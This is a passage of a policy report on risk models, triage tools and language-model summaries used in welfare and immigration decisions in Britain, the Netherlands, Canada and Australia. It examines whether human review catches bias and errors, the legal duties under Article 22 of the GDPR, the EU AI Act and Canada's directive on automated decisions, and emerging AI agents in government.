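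Outside scrutiny since then has added little public evidence. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry in August 2026 after the department let it see classified information. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records the department's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That does not rule out unequal treatment, because other facts can stand in for nationality. Amsterdam's model did not use protected characteristics either.

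In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), avoided the question. It gave none of the figures and stated that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be accurate, since the advances model sends requests to caseworkers rather than fraud investigators.

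The department calls human review the "ultimate safeguard", yet its audit judges the model against caseworkers' decisions without checking whether those decisions are right. Biased caseworkers could therefore hide bias in the model. In the example of groups A and B, suppose caseworkers refuse every wrong claim, but also refuse the claims of half the honest people flagged in group A and a tenth of those flagged in group B. They will refuse 560 of the 1,000 flagged claims in group A and 130 of the 400 in group B. An audit like the department's would report that 56% of flags were right for group A and 33% for group B, when the true figures were 12% and 25%. The flags would therefore appear more accurate for group A, when they were actually less accurate.

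Hiding the risk score from caseworkers does not prevent this, because they can still see evidence in the file that may reveal the claimant is foreign.

### The Dutch review of nine algorithms

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine government algorithms against basic requirements, including those for responsibility, data quality, privacy and security. Three met all the requirements. The other six had shortcomings that exposed the government to risks such as bias, unauthorised access and poor control over how the software performed.

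In 2024 the court followed this with a survey of AI across central government. It counted 433 systems, and only about 5% appeared in the public algorithm register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

This kind of review can catch the failings that preceded the childcare benefits scandal, such as the tax authority not assessing its model's effect on human rights. It is less suited to finding out how officials handle individual files. An agency could name a responsible manager, document its data and secure its passwords, and still have staff who accept every flag. Canada's 2023 audit of immigration processing came closer to measuring the effects on people, but it examined waiting times, not officers' judgement.

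### Is a biased model worse than what it replaced?

Agencies chose people for investigation long before they had machine learning, often on poor evidence. For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a spreadsheet that calculated fraud risk from facts such as whether someone drove a taxi or lived in a poor neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that no outsider had ever validated it. A machine-learning model with known biases could easily be better than this spreadsheet.

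Random selection is a fairer alternative, but it finds fewer violations. Rotterdam evaluated its own model and found it only 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. About 21% of a random sample of recipients had broken a rule, sometimes unintentionally. If the 50% applies to the people the city investigated, 1,000 random investigations would have found about 210 violations, while 1,000 chosen by the model would have found about 315 and reduced the number of investigations of people who had broken no rule from 790 to 685.

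Those figures support using the model, but only weakly. Random selection would have spread the needless investigations across all recipients, while the model concentrated them on people such as young migrant mothers. The investigations could be very unpleasant. In *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing quotes a Rotterdam claimant who told a council committee that officials came into people's homes in threes and searched everything, including the laundry basket.

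Of these cases, only Amsterdam has published figures on bias in the caseworkers' selections. The original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers had been, but after the correction it looked considerably fairer than they did. The bias reversed during the live pilot, and the city could not repeat the comparison because the model had replaced the caseworkers completely. If the city had left a random half of the applications to them, it would have known whether the new bias against women was worse than the old one.

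The public knows about these models partly because of luck and persistence. Rotterdam released its data by mistake. Amsterdam cooperated willingly, but privacy law required it to run the journalists' tests itself and send back totals. It could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the British department went to court to keep details of its model's data risks secret. The department also withheld information from 17 fields of the model's official transparency record. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. The agencies with the best-documented failures may therefore be more open than the others rather than worse.

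The British department is now testing another model, which would choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions. Those reviews found something wrong in about 20% of cases in 2024-25. The department can compare the model's results with that rate, but it has no comparable figure for how often its reviewers are right.

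## What does the law require of human review, and can courts enforce it?

Laws on automated decisions mostly govern whether a person takes part, what powers that person has and what the agency must tell the public. They rarely require the agency to find out how often its reviewers are right. Courts can enforce some of these duties, but a judge hearing an individual case usually examines the reasons for the decision and learns little about the software behind it.

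### The rules in December 2026

Canada's federal rules get stricter as the possible harm increases. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* ties its requirements to the level a system receives in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. In the directive's 2023 wording, they include these:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decide | Software alone | Software alone | A human must make the final decision | A human must make the final decision |
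| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Level II covers decisions with moderate effects that are likely to be short-term and reversible. At that level, software can refuse someone without any official seeing the file. From level II upwards, at least one qualified expert must review the system, and the department must publish the findings. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, test for bias before launch and monitor the results. Systems that predate June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can impose consequences, but the directive creates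 no new appeal for the person affected.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The most important exception to this prohibition for welfare and immigration agencies is that a national law can authorise such decisions if it also protects people's rights.

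The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each result. Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman whose loan application was rejected after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but cited trade secrecy when she asked what had gone into it. It also argued that lenders made the decisions. The German court handling her case saw a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not made, and the lender could not explain a score it did not understand.

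The CJEU held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. Here a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions* that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

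The EU's AI Act regulates the reviewer's working conditions in more detail. *Article 14* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the systems. Under *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. High-risk uses include deciding eligibility for public benefits and many tasks in migration and asylum.

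These oversight duties have not started, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by the new date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. The main reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

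Article 86 may already apply. It gives people affected by certain high-risk systems the right to ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It was due to start in August 2026, and the postponement does not mention it. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so an agency could argue that nobody can use the right yet.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now loosened it. On 5 February 2026, new provisions replaced the general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards, as Erskine-Fox describes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Software can now make many significant decisions alone, but stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The agency must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, challenge it and obtain human intervention, according to the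 business guide *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

Australia's general framework, which the Robodebt Royal Commission called for, is still only planned. For now, agencies rely on individual Acts that authorise software to make decisions.

### An unlawful calculation

These rules might not have prevented Robodebt, because its officials asked lawyers for advice and then concealed it. A Canadian department could likewise consult its lawyers, as the directive requires, and ignore their advice. The directive also requires scheduled checks that a system's outcomes comply with the law, but the department would do these checks itself.

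The directive would probably cover Robodebt, because averaging replaced an officer's judgement about what someone had earned and the legislation did not prescribe averaging. But the Government of Canada exempts plain calculations, and dividing a year's income by 26 is one, so officials who wanted to avoid scrutiny could have claimed the exemption, at least until somebody challenged it.

Article 22 would have been more of an obstacle to the original online version, which raised debts without a person considering each case. The government would have had to ask Parliament for a law authorising those decisions and protecting recipients. Officials had removed legislation of that kind from their proposal.

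From early 2017, a staff member had to act before the system averaged anyone's income, so the government could have argued that its decisions were no longer solely automated. The SCHUFA ruling weakens that argument if staff nearly always accepted the software's result, but the ruling concerned a score that one company sent to another, not a calculation within a department.

The GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate might have helped more, because a record of A$1,000 in earnings for a fortnight in which someone had no work is inaccurate even if officials approve it. The AI Act would probably not have helped, because it covers systems that infer their outputs and is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people.

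Britain's new provisions would have given Robodebt recipients a right to human intervention, but an official who applied the same formula again would have calculated the same debt. Australia's planned framework could do better if it requires agencies to publish their rules. If the government had published a description of Robodebt in 2015, an outside lawyer could have spotted the income averaging before any recipient sued.

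### An unexplained flag

Under Article 22, a Dutch parent could argue that the risk model made an automated decision when it selected an application for checking. An official became involved only afterwards, and being selected might well "significantly" affect a family waiting for money to pay a nursery. If a court agreed, the parent could demand meaningful information about the logic involved. The argument is stronger for the automatic label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", because no person applied it and it stopped parents from repaying in instalments.

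The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, after most of the harm had happened. The Dutch regulator's later fines did not depend on whether an official had reviewed a case.

The AI Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, will require public authorities to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The tax authority made no such assessment before launching its model. Its officials also did not know why the model had selected a case, so they could hardly have interpreted its output as the Act requires. The European Union's 2026 amendment extends permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to agencies that need the data to detect and correct bias. That could help auditors who have been unable to compare error rates between groups.

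But an explanation would not have saved many parents. Suppose the tax authority had told the mother who was €500 short that a model selected her application because of her income and family size, and that an official then found the missing payment. That would have explained the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but she would still have owed €13,500.

Canada's directive would require the department to publish an impact assessment and, at the higher impact levels, explain each refusal to the person concerned. But it does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's main child benefit. The Dutch scandal also took place inside a tax authority, so a similar scandal in Canada might fall outside the directive.

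### A slower queue

The directive already required Canada's immigration department to monitor its spousal tool for unintended outcomes, but it was the Auditor General who, two years after the tool's launch, exposed the longer waits for applications left to officers.

A couple in the slower queue had no refusal to challenge. Canadian courts can order the government to decide an application after an unreasonable delay, but the couple would have to show that their own wait was unreasonable. They could not learn from their file alone that the tool had sent almost all Haitian applicants to manual review.

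European law might not cover the delay either. To use Article 22, the couple would have to persuade a court that being put in a slower queue affected them about as seriously as a legal decision would. A few weeks probably would not count, but an extra year of uncertainty about whether they could live together might. Britain's new provisions also require the person to show a legal or similarly significant effect.

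The AI Act is more promising because it requires agencies to monitor high-risk systems. If an agency has reason to think a system endangers fundamental rights, it must tell the authorities and suspend the system. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, but not those that profile people, so it would probably cover a triage tool that learned its rules from past applicants. But the Act does not require equal waiting times, and the agency would do most of the monitoring itself.

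### A reviewer in name only

Australia's aged care assessment delegate signs a funding decision but cannot change the funding level that the algorithm produces. Canada's directive would apparently allow this arrangement even at level IV. It requires a human to make the final decision, which the delegate formally does, but it doesn't require that person to be able to reach a different result.

Under British law, more depends on what the person does. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Under the regulator's draft guidance, as summarised by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, token review does not count and the reviewer should have real authority. The delegate would almost certainly fail that test. In the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018)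 also requires anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

However, when a decision fails the test in Britain, the agency only has to provide safeguards, including human intervention for people who seek it. The failure does not itself make the decision unlawful. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them ask for a human, and the reviewers correct every mistake they see. The other 950 remain wrongly refused, but the agency can report that its reviewers made no mistakes. Evidence from Robodebt's tribunal and Australia's aged care reviews suggests that few people ask.

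Agencies may also misjudge how much humans are involved in their decisions. When the regulator examined recruitment software, many employers said their tools only supported human decisions, but there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. An agency that makes the same mistake will not tell people about safeguards that it wrongly thinks do not apply.

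The SCHUFA ruling offers courts a way to examine how a decision was made, even when an official signed it. But to tell whether officials agreed with the automated output or copied it, a court, like anyone interpreting an override rate, would need to know what else they read and how much time they had.

The AI Act most directly addresses the delegate's lack of power by requiring that reviewers have authority and be able to disregard or override the output. An EU agency that copied the Australian arrangement after the start date would therefore breach this requirement if the tool counted as an AI system. The Act also generally requires two competent people to verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for migration, border control and asylum.

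Authority alone does not make a reviewer notice mistakes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to help reviewers "remain aware" of automation bias, but the professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed a discriminatory model despite a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address the causes of automation bias in a system's design and the setting in which people use it. For example, a developer cannot prevent an agency from giving each official 200 files a day.

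A duty to measure how well officials catch mistakes would be easier to enforce. An agency could mix files with known mistakes into officials' ordinary work, without affecting real claimants, and report how many of the mistakes they caught. If they caught 10 out of 100, a regulator would not need to argue about whether the officials' involvement was "meaningful".

### What visa applicants have had to prove

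Canada's Federal Court has examined human review in a series of cases about Chinook, the spreadsheet program that visa officers use to view files and draft refusals. The judge in these cases considers whether the officer's decision was reasonable and the process fair. The judge can send the application back for a new decision but does not decide whether to grant the visa.

Early challenges to the software itself failed. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant argued that the department had used AI, through Chinook, to refuse a work permit. The judge found that an officer had made the decision and held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*). In *Raja* (2023), the applicant objected that Chinook could extract information and generate notes faster than an ordinary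 review. He lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss an important point or had denied him a fair hearing.

Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. The refusal in *Safarian* (2023) consisted largely of stock wording that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge accepted that officers can use stock wording, but he had to be satisfied that they had considered the facts. He found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer's reasons did not meaningfully respond to the applicant's fairly detailed explanation of her study plan and change of career. The same judge noted that the officer had used Chinook but did not find that it had caused the mistake. He added that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

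The Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) tested both approaches. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, wanted to study for a master's degree in management in Canada and bring her son. She had run a production business until the pandemic halted it, and she explained how the course would help her start another. The officer doubted that she would leave Canada afterwards, partly because her son was coming with her, and also saw no logical progression in her studies and career.

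Mehrara won on those points. The officer had not explained why travelling with her son would weaken her reasons to return when her husband was staying in Iran, or why her detailed plan was unconvincing. The judge ordered a different officer to decide the application again.

Her arguments about Chinook failed. She claimed that it had fettered the officer's discretion, meaning it had restricted a judgement the officer was supposed to make freely. Her lawyers estimated how little time the officer could have spent on the file, but the government disputed the estimate and the judge found that it rested on untested assumptions. Her lawyers also submitted a 1,105-page expert affidavit on the department's technology. The judge admitted it but gave no weight to the parts that were legal argument.

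### Why the court looks at the reasons

The court's approach follows from the purpose of judicial review in Canada. Officials have to justify how they use public power, mainly through their written reasons. A refusal is unreasonable if those reasons ignore important evidence, and the test is the same whether the officer read the evidence in a Chinook spreadsheet or a paper file.

Chinook's working notes are temporary reminders that officers write while considering a file, and a user manual compares them to a "post-it note". The judge in *Mehrara* also thought judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine officers' every passing thought as well as their final reasons. Courts presume that officers have considered all the evidence, because otherwise officers would have to discuss every document. The judge refused to drop this presumption for cases processed with Chinook.

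This approach can favour applicants. To win, Mehrara only had to compare her submissions with what the officer had written. She did not have to understand Chinook or prove that it had malfunctioned. The judge stressed that the presumption should not be hard to overcome when an officer's reasons leave out important evidence.

Judicial review works less well when software affects which files officers read closely. Suppose 200 applications have similar minor weaknesses, and a risk indicator marks half of them. Officers study the marked files closely and refuse 40 of the 100. They read the others quickly and refuse 10. Each of the 40 refusals may have adequate reasons, but about 30 of those people would have received visas if nobody had marked their files. A judge reviewing one of these files could not see that. If the indicator was a stand-in for nationality, the court could uphold each refusal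 and miss the discrimination.

Explaining a decision well also does not protect people from a bad rule. Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing benefit rule for years, and an official could have justified its results in a clear and complete letter.

### Proving the effect of deleted material

Mehrara's lawyers wanted the working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheet that Chinook had produced for her application. They did not ask the court to order disclosure, the normal route, because the department no longer had the material. According to the judgment, the department systematically deletes everything its processing technology generates each day.

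The judge considered the request anyway and decided that the missing material was not relevant. The applicant's case was essentially that her evidence did not match the officer's reasons, and she could prove that without the material. The evidence also indicated that, apart from the working notes, the spreadsheet only organised information already in the main case system. The applicant's file recorded "N/A" for risk indicators, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were.

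That was a sensible result for Mehrara, but it creates a circular problem for someone whose refusal has better reasons. To get the tool's output, an applicant has to connect it to a specific error, which they may not be able to identify without first seeing the output. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes what applicants are entitled to know about such technology after *Mehrara* as "not much at all".

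The judge warned that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", and that the record might be incomplete in other cases, especially where risk indicators were present. CILA, a group of immigration lawyers, expects the warning to help future challenges. But it was not an order, and the department won on this issue.

The CJEU handled a similar lack of information differently. It placed legal duties on SCHUFA because SCHUFA knew how its score worked, while the borrower and the lender did not. A Canadian court could do something comparable while still focusing on reasons. If a file contained a risk indicator and the department had deleted the related output, the court could require the department to show that the indicator had not affected the decision. The department is much better placed to prove this than an applicant in Tehran.

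Keeping the records would be simpler. People outside Canada whose applications are refused generally have 60 days to go to the Federal Court, so keeping records for six months, the AI Act's minimum, would give most of them time to start a case. The department would then have to preserve their records until the case ended, which can take longer than six months. Mehrara filed her case in 2023 and received judgment in October 2024. Six months is also too short for faults that take years to emerge, as Robodebt's did, so the department could keep a random sample of complete records for longer, including what the officer saw and when. Auditors could use the sample to check whether officers had treated similar applicants differently after seeing a risk indicator, which no single applicant could prove.

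## What happens when a language model reads the file for the official?

Chinook mostly rearranges information already in a visa applicant's file, while a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes new text. It can turn a 50-page interview into a page of notes, or draft the letter explaining a refusal.

An official who receives a fluent summary of a file may feel that they have already read it, whereas one who receives only a risk score has to open the file to learn anything about the case. If a model then drafts the reasons for the decision from that summary, the official can compare the draft with the summary, find that the two agree and sign without opening an original document. But the draft repeats any mistakes in the summary, so the two will agree even when the summary is wrong.

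### Which mistakes can a reader notice?

Suppose Ana, the café worker applying for a benefit, sends in payslips, bank statements and a letter in which her employer explains that the café closed for three weeks in March. A language model summarises them for her caseworker.

The model might invent a fact, such as a second job that Ana never had. The caseworker could notice this from the summary alone if the job were absurd or contradicted something else on the page, but a few shifts in another café would look like any other fact.

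The model might instead leave the employer's letter out of the summary. A caseworker who reads only the summary has almost no chance of noticing, because nothing in it shows that a letter is missing.

Errors of emphasis are even harder to find. The summary might open with a £400 deposit, without explaining it, and mention only in its last line that Ana's sister had lent her the money. Every statement is true, so a caseworker who checked each one against the file would find nothing wrong. But they would have read most of the summary with a suspicion that the bank statements do not justify.

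A reviewer can catch made-up facts by tracing each statement to its source, but has to know the whole file to catch omissions and misplaced emphasis. Ana knows the file, but she would usually see only the final decision.

### The refusal of Kémy Adé

In late February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that she had a doctorate in the immunology of ageing and was working as a research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University. In its refusal letter, the department said her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed, and listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. Adé had never done that work or described it in her application.

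The letter included a disclaimer that the department had used generative AI to help process her application. The Toronto Star, which broke the story, believed this was the first such disclosure in a Canadian immigration refusal. According to the disclaimer, an officer had verified all the generated content, and the department had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision (haroldbasset, in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, quotes the newspaper's account).

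Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, believed the AI had made up the job description. "I would love to see what the officer saw," he said, as quoted in Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026). (The headline gets Adé's nationality wrong.) The department replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role. It reopened the file after Vukelic asked for reconsideration, but neither side appears to have announced a new decision.

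The cause is still uncertain. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, reports that the department referred to a completely different occupation code from the one in Adé's application. Each Canadian code has a list of typical duties, so the wiring and robot panels may have come from the official description of a different job. If so, a person or a program chose the wrong code, and the model may have summarised that code's description accurately.

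In November 2026 a Federal Court judge overturned a decision to strip a man of refugee status, partly because the refugee board had quoted a court ruling that does not exist. Language models are known to invent quotations like this, but the error does not prove that AI was involved. Nobody raised AI in the case, and the man's lawyer attributes the error to carelessness, according to Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*. The board directs its members not to use AI when they write decisions.

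Human review failed to stop Adé's false duties, whatever produced them. An officer who compared the letter with her employment documents would have seen the problem within a minute. The error was also among the easiest to catch, because building robot panels is plainly not an immunologist's job. An officer who missed it would be unlikely to notice a missing reference letter.

One refusal is not enough to tell how often this happens, and the public learned of this one because the duties listed in the letter were so absurd. If the letter had listed the duties of a laboratory technician instead, Adé might have assumed she had described her work badly.

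### Is summarising a file part of deciding it?

The department told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI tools when deciding an application. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister from two weeks before the refusal, also rules out such tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". But it lists summaries among the department's uses of generative AI, and describes a new internal chatbot that helps staff write, edit, summarise and analyse. In November 2024 the department had told Parliament only that it did not use "external" generative AI tools to support these decisions, according to openparliament.ca (2024).

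The department's first AI strategy, published in the same month as Adé's refusal, offers a way to reconcile these statements (Moosapeta and Shank, 2026, *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy*). IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* treats creating summaries and producing documents as "everyday" administrative tasks that carry low risk and are not part of decision-making. It rates the risk as medium when AI informs decision-makers, for example by identifying anomalies. The department is not looking to adopt fully autonomous AI, but it has internal guidelines for using generative AI in application processing, so it evidently expects some use there.

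Under these definitions, an officer could rely on a model's summary of an applicant's job and the decision would still count as made without generative AI. But Adé's refusal depended on her duties, so any software that described them contributed to the decision. Summarising the evidence in someone's application belongs at least in the medium-risk category, although summarising research papers for the department's library may well be low risk.

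In its strategy, the department also promises to identify AI-generated output and validate it rigorously against reliable sources. It deserves credit for identifying the output, because without the disclaimer Adé could not have known that AI was involved. But "verified" could mean that an officer had opened her employer's letter, or only that the text seemed sensible.

The *Practice notice* from Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board requires anyone who submits a document containing AI-generated text to declare it and name the person who reviewed and verified the content. The immigration department could hold its officers to the same standard and record which source documents they opened.

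Applicants can now do some of the checking themselves. Since 26 May 2026 the department has sent the officer's notes to most people whose permanent residence applications it refuses, according to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025). Someone in Adé's position could use them to find an invented duty or see that the officer never mentioned an important letter. But the notes arrive after the refusal, and although they explain the officer's reasons, they may not include a summary the officer relied on.

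### Britain's AI summaries of asylum interviews

Britain has published better figures. Between May and December 2024, the Home Office piloted two tools for officials who decide asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to condense claimants' interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search is a chatbot that finds and summarises the department's information about conditions in other countries.

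The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared 334 cases from caseworkers who had the summary tool with 95 from caseworkers who did not. Those with the tool spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. These figures rely on times the caseworkers logged themselves.

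Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They found that 9% were inaccurate or incomplete and removed them from the pilot. The Home Office then reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. This is reassuring about summaries that have already been checked, but it gives little evidence of how caseworkers would cope with the 9% that were removed. The 23-minute saving also leaves out the specialists' time. If they spent longer than that on each summary, the pilot saved no staff time overall.

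Only 26 caseworkers answered the Home Office survey. 77% felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23%, or about six people, were not fully confident in it. Their doubts were hard to resolve because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said the omission reduced the time they saved.

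None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. But people may not be able to detect such influence, just as the food assistance caseworkers in Los Angeles could not tell how accurate their chatbot was.

The policy search tool saved more time, an average of 37 minutes a case. It provides references, and caseworkers have to open the full country document before relying on the tool. Users reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. But only 54% of survey respondents said they would keep using it, and some saw no advantage over searching the documents directly.

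The Home Office has since put both tools into use. The search tool has been in place since at least November 2025, according to *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by the digital rights group Open Rights Group. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament on 28 April 2026 that the summary tool had become operational the day before, but called it "not yet fully operational" in another answer that day.

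No newer error rate is public. When an MP asked for one in April, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, repeated the 2024 figures. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so the rate may now be much lower, but the department should measure it on real transcripts.

Another MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that the department has regular quality checks and a system for reporting errors. He did not mention specialists checking summaries in advance. If nobody does this and the rate is still 9%, about 900 of every 10,000 summaries caseworkers receive will be faulty. Many of the faults may be trivial, but an official can refuse an asylum claim because two dates seem inconsistent.

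Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that misinterpretation is a greater risk in interviews with people whose first language is not English. A summary might report that a claimant changed her account of an arrest but leave out the confused question that led to the change. The legal opinion stresses that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" rather than just organising the sources. Its authors think this could help applicants challenge decisions, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. An applicant would first have to learn that a caseworker had used the tools, however. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for the borders inspectorate to investigate.

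### When checking costs more than reading

It is unclear how a summary saves 23 minutes if caseworkers must still read the whole transcript. It may save them a second reading, since the Home Office describes the tool partly as a way to get back into a case, and users called the summary a refresher. That use is fairly safe, and much safer than replacing the first reading, because someone who remembers the interview has a chance of noticing what the summary left out.

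Suppose a caseworker would take 72 minutes to review a transcript without help. The summary takes five minutes to read and contains 20 statements. The caseworker can check a statement in one minute if it has a page reference, or three minutes if they have to search the transcript.

| What the caseworker does | Total time | Time saved | What careful checking can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the summary | 5 minutes | 67 minutes | Obvious inventions |
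| Checks every statement, using page references | 25 minutes | 47 minutes | Inventions |
| Checks every statement, without references | 65 minutes | 7 minutes | Inventions |
| Reads the summary and the whole transcript | 77 minutes | −5 minutes | Inventions, omissions and misplaced emphasis |

If each statement takes about three minutes and 20 seconds to check, checking them uses up the time the model saved. Page references therefore help a lot by making checks faster, and they are clearly feasible, since the assistant for the Los Angeles debt court highlights the supporting lines in the original documents. But a caseworker who follows every reference can still miss something the model left out from the pages between them.

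Full verification takes longer than working without a summary, unless the summary makes the transcript quicker to read. If the summary helped the caseworker read 10% faster, the last row of the table would show a saving of about two minutes, which is small compared with the 23 minutes in the pilot.

The larger saving would still be valuable. Saving 23 minutes on each of 10,000 cases would free about 3,800 hours, which officials could use to decide other cases sooner. A model can also process every page of a long transcript, whereas a tired official may skim the last ten. The Home Office did not measure how often caseworkers overlook important facts when they work without a summary. If they did so in, say, 15% of cases, a tool that makes comparable mistakes in 9% could improve decisions even without full checking. The specialists who reviewed the AI summaries could measure this by reviewing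 notes that caseworkers wrote unaided.

The Home Office could also save time by requiring a full reading only before a refusal. Suppose caseworkers use page references to check the statements in every summary, grant half the claims on that basis, and read the whole transcript before refusing the rest. Grants would take 25 minutes and refusals 97, because a refusal would require both the check and the full reading. The average would be 61 minutes, a saving of 11 minutes a case. Nobody would be refused asylum without an official reading the whole transcript. However, the department would have to relax its rule that caseworkers read all the evidence, and it would grant some claims because the summary left out evidence that should have led to a refusal.

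## What would oversight of AI agents in government need?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and records, with little direction at each step. It can take the next step itself, whereas a language model that summarises an asylum interview leaves that to a caseworker. If Ana's benefits office used an agent, the agent could detect a missing payslip, email her employer, correct her earnings in the case system, recalculate her award and write to her about the change.

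There is little public evidence that any agency lets an agent do all of that with a visa or benefit case. Governments are writing rules for agents while most of their projects are still plans, so they can test the oversight before people depend on it.

### Working systems, pilots and plans

The clearest working example of an AI agent in government answers travellers' questions for the US Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers. The agency uses it in about 100,000 conversations a month, according to *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month* (Robles, 2026). The supplier, Salesforce, says the agent resolves 96% of enquiries without passing them to a person. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a traveller who gets wrong advice may not find out until they reach the airport.

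Some American states also use AI to process unemployment claims, permits and court cases, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), but AI can process a claim without having the power to act on it.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. Anthropic is building an assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's website, that will start by helping job seekers. Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* describes it as optional, with a pilot expected later in 2026. According to Loosemore's *What the Cabinet Secretary's new Frontier Teams will need* (2026), Britain also plans small "Frontier Teams" to redesign public services and has a new £50 million AI fund. In June 2026 the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, promised a first AI-enabled platform within 30 days to reduce a backlog in a programme for immigrants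 who arrived as children (IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026)). He did not make clear how much the platform would decide.

Australian officials are more cautious. Jonathon Thorpe, a deputy head of Services Australia, which pays benefits, said in September 2026 that he saw agents working behind staff rather than in front of them, according to Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026). Thorpe and a senior tax official also expect people to send their own agents to claim benefits or file tax returns. Both said the government was a long way from dealing with such agents, because it cannot yet verify whom an agent represents or say who is liable when one makes a mistake.

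Britain's main digital regulators wrote to companies in November 2026 urging them to discuss personal agents "early and openly". But *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that its author knew of no published government position on agents that use public services on someone's behalf.

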